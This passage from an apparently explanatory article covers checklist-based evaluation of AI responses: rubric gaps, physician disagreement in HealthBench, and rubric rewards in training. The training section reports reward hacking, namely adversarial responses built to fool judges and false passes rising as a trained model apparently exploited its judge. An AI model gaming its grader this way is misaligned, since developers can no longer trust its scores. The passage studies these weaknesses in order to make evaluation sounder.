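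This was an easy test for RubricHub, because it had most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A small model that only checked whether that abstract supported each answer did nearly as well. The experiment therefore shows that specific facts are valuable when the person or model writing the checklist already has them, which is often not the case.

### From medical answers to instructions

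The medical percentages don't apply directly to instruction following, because most of the planted errors were false statements, which need not break any instruction. The writer of a medical rubric has to anticipate what could be false, whereas most of the requirements for an instruction-following checklist are already written down. The checklist should therefore miss a smaller share of the failures it is meant to find, but still miss some, because even a hand-written list can omit a requirement, as Qi and colleagues found.

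The explanation for the misses does apply here. If no checklist item covers the part of a response that is wrong, the error cannot change the marks. Checklists are especially likely to miss additions, because they mostly test whether required content is present. The invented Friday and a fabricated study are both additions of this kind. An email could also promise compensation or mention another customer's order without affecting any of the seven marks.

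Generic checklist items, whether about instruction-following or medical accuracy, don't specify what a correct response must contain. The judge has to work out what the instructions require to answer "Does the email follow all the instructions?" and has to know the relevant medicine to answer "Is the answer medically accurate?"

### When people disagree about a mark

Unlike in the cases above, there is sometimes no single right answer about whether a response is faulty. Two careful people may mark an item such as "Is the tone warm?" differently without either making a mistake.

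Even experts often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion in HealthBench. For part of the benchmark, physicians marked responses against 34 criteria that many questions share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and two physicians marked nearly every case. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all marks were "yes", two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

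Disagreement between physicians also limits any judge's measured accuracy. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, a judge can match only one of them in each of those cases. Even an ideal judge would therefore agree with one physician chosen at random on only about 89% of all cases.

Whether physicians disagreed depended mostly on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, and differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in marks. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in marks, but no more than 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed.

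When several responses are sampled, an item's pass rate may be more trustworthy than the individual marks. Two people might each find seven of ten emails warm but choose different ones. Both would report a pass rate of 70%. If a tester then compared the passing emails with the failing ones to find the cause of the failures, the result would depend on whose marks they used.

Scores that require every item to pass are more fragile. If two people disagreed on each item of a five-item checklist 22.5% of the time, and the disagreements were independent, they would give a response identical marks on all five items only 28% of the time.

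In the HealthBench data, some disagreement that looks like a difference of opinion may come from missing information, which the tester can supply. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the prompts according to their uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% when the medical question itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Similarly, "Keep it short" becomes easier to mark once the shop says that the email must fit on a phone screen.

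Better information won't resolve every disagreement between physicians. The uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician marked the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the remaining variation came from lasting differences of opinion and how much from physicians' answers varying from day to day.

If the shop can't define "warm" more precisely, several people should mark each email, and the tester should report the share who answer "yes". A single yes-or-no mark would hide the difference between an email that four out of five people find warm and one that two out of five do. It can also help to report the full-pass rate with and without the disputed item. If removing the item raises the rate from 40% to 75%, many of the apparent failures depend on what people count as warm.

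### Training on the checklist

Developers also use checklists to train models. The model writes several responses, a judge scores them against the checklist, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. If the developer later tests the model with the same checklist and judge, a higher score could mean that the model follows instructions better, or only that it has learned what this judge accepts. Requirements missing from the list earn no reward, so training gives the model no incentive to meet them.

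A single wrong mark can matter a great deal here. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model that answers questions about images, using a method that compares eight responses to the same question. How strongly training encourages or discourages a response depends on its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

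As a simplified example, suppose the checklist has one item, all eight responses break it, and the judge wrongly passes one. The average score is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The wrongly passed response gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces whatever caused the false pass. If the judge wrongly passed 11.5% of violations, independently of each other, such a group would contain at least one false pass 62% of the time.

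Yu and colleagues tried to make their judge harder to exploit. For a criterion with an exact answer, a model copies the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The model gets neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't fill in an answer missing from the response. For other criteria, a judge compares the response with a written reference, again without the image.

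The system was then audited with 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 abnormal ones. The abnormal set had 250 responses of each type: reasoning about the question with no final answer, irrelevant responses, plausible but wrong responses, and adversarial responses designed to fool the judge. The last four columns give the percentage of false passes.

| Set-up | Accuracy, ordinary responses (%) | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
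|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Correct values visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No code check | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The set-up without a code check was the most accurate on ordinary responses, but it passed more bad responses of every type than the standard set-up did. With only 250 responses of each type, some of these differences could be chance. Still, the audit shows that 95% accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual ones that training may come to favor.

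The audit tested the judge, so it doesn't show that the trained model learned to exploit these weaknesses. The share of false passes grew as Mahmoud and colleagues trained their model, which is more direct evidence of exploitation.

Yu and colleagues also tested the trained model on 15 public benchmarks. Its average score rose from 73.5 to as much as 78.2, depending on the training data, which is better evidence of improvement than a higher training reward would be. However, they saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the best average on those same benchmarks, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

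A developer can apply the same idea to a single checklist by holding out some items. The shop might reward the model for items 1 to 4 but test it on all six. The prompt still contains every instruction, so a model that has improved at following instructions in general should also do better on items 5 and 6. If the pass rate on items 1 to 4 rises from 75% to 95% while the rate on items 5 and 6 stays at 80%, the model has probably learned only the rewarded items.

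A test on held-out checklist items should also use new prompts and a different judge. Held-out items lose their value if the developer keeps adjusting the training until scores on them improve, because the developer is then using them to guide the training too. And they can reveal only the failures that somebody thought to write an item for.

### Looking for what the list missed

To find other failures, someone has to read the prompt and response without the checklist and describe anything wrong with the response. Full passes are the best place to start, because any fault in them is one that the checklist missed or the judge overlooked. If a reader finds nothing wrong in 29 randomly chosen full passes, the earlier formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in ten full passes has a fault that this reader would notice.

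When the reader finds a broken instruction, the tester can add an item to the checklist and mark the saved responses again. For the invented delivery date, the new item might be "Does the email avoid giving a delivery date that is not in the prompt?" if the shop agrees that the model shouldn't guess. Tkachenko and colleagues' probes automate a similar search, but a person who knows the shop's customers may notice problems that a model would miss.

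Planting errors is another useful check. A colleague who hasn't seen the list can take a perfect email and write ten versions, each with one serious fault. If four versions still get full marks, the tester has four gaps to examine. This takes much less work than the medical experiment and tests the checklist the shop will use.

Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 error types. On HealthBench answers, these criteria detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of wrong treatments. These figures are optimistic because each criterion described exactly the type of error the researchers had planted. The judge also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

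The researchers also tried checking facts against web searches. A model split each answer into separate claims, searched for evidence on each and flagged any it classified as unsupported. They tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the planted error had not changed the score. The system picked out the error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall.

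However, the system also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error of this kind. The system would catch about eight of these, but it would also flag something in about 50 of the other 90 answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody had verified that the original answers had no errors. Either way, a person would have to examine more than half of the answers.

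Fact-checking should work better for the shop, because its records contain the order number, the cause of the delay and any delivery date. A program or judge can compare each claim in the email with the record instead of searching the web. If the record has no delivery date, the email's "Friday" is unsupported.

Repeated samples can also help here if someone compares their content as well as their marks. If four emails promise Friday and three promise Monday, at least some of the dates are wrong, even if every email passes every checklist item. Agreement among all seven would not show that the date is right.

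### Why overall ratings do not solve the problem

A judge who gives a response an overall rating, or picks the better of two, can notice faults that a checklist leaves out. This is the main argument for working without a checklist, but the judge may still miss those faults. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, who planted flaws in good answers and found that model judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. In IF-RewardBench, judges also ranked responses better with a checklist than by comparing them directly.

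It is also harder to find out what an overall judgement missed. If a judge gives the email about Friday 8 out of 10, the tester can't tell whether it overlooked the date, noticed it and deducted a point, or deducted points for something else. Choosing the better of two emails doesn't reveal the fault if both promise Friday. With a checklist, the tester can read the seven items, see that none concerns delivery dates and add one.

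On HealthBench, broad criteria shared by many questions detected wrong treatments about as well as relevant specific criteria did, but they were hardly better than chance at detecting wrong dosages and thresholds. The shop could therefore combine the two approaches by asking one broad question after the checklist, such as "Is there any other reason not to send this email?", and having a person read every email that the judge flags. It should exclude the answers from the full-pass rate, because a "yes" might concern a broken instruction, a false statement or merely a matter of taste.
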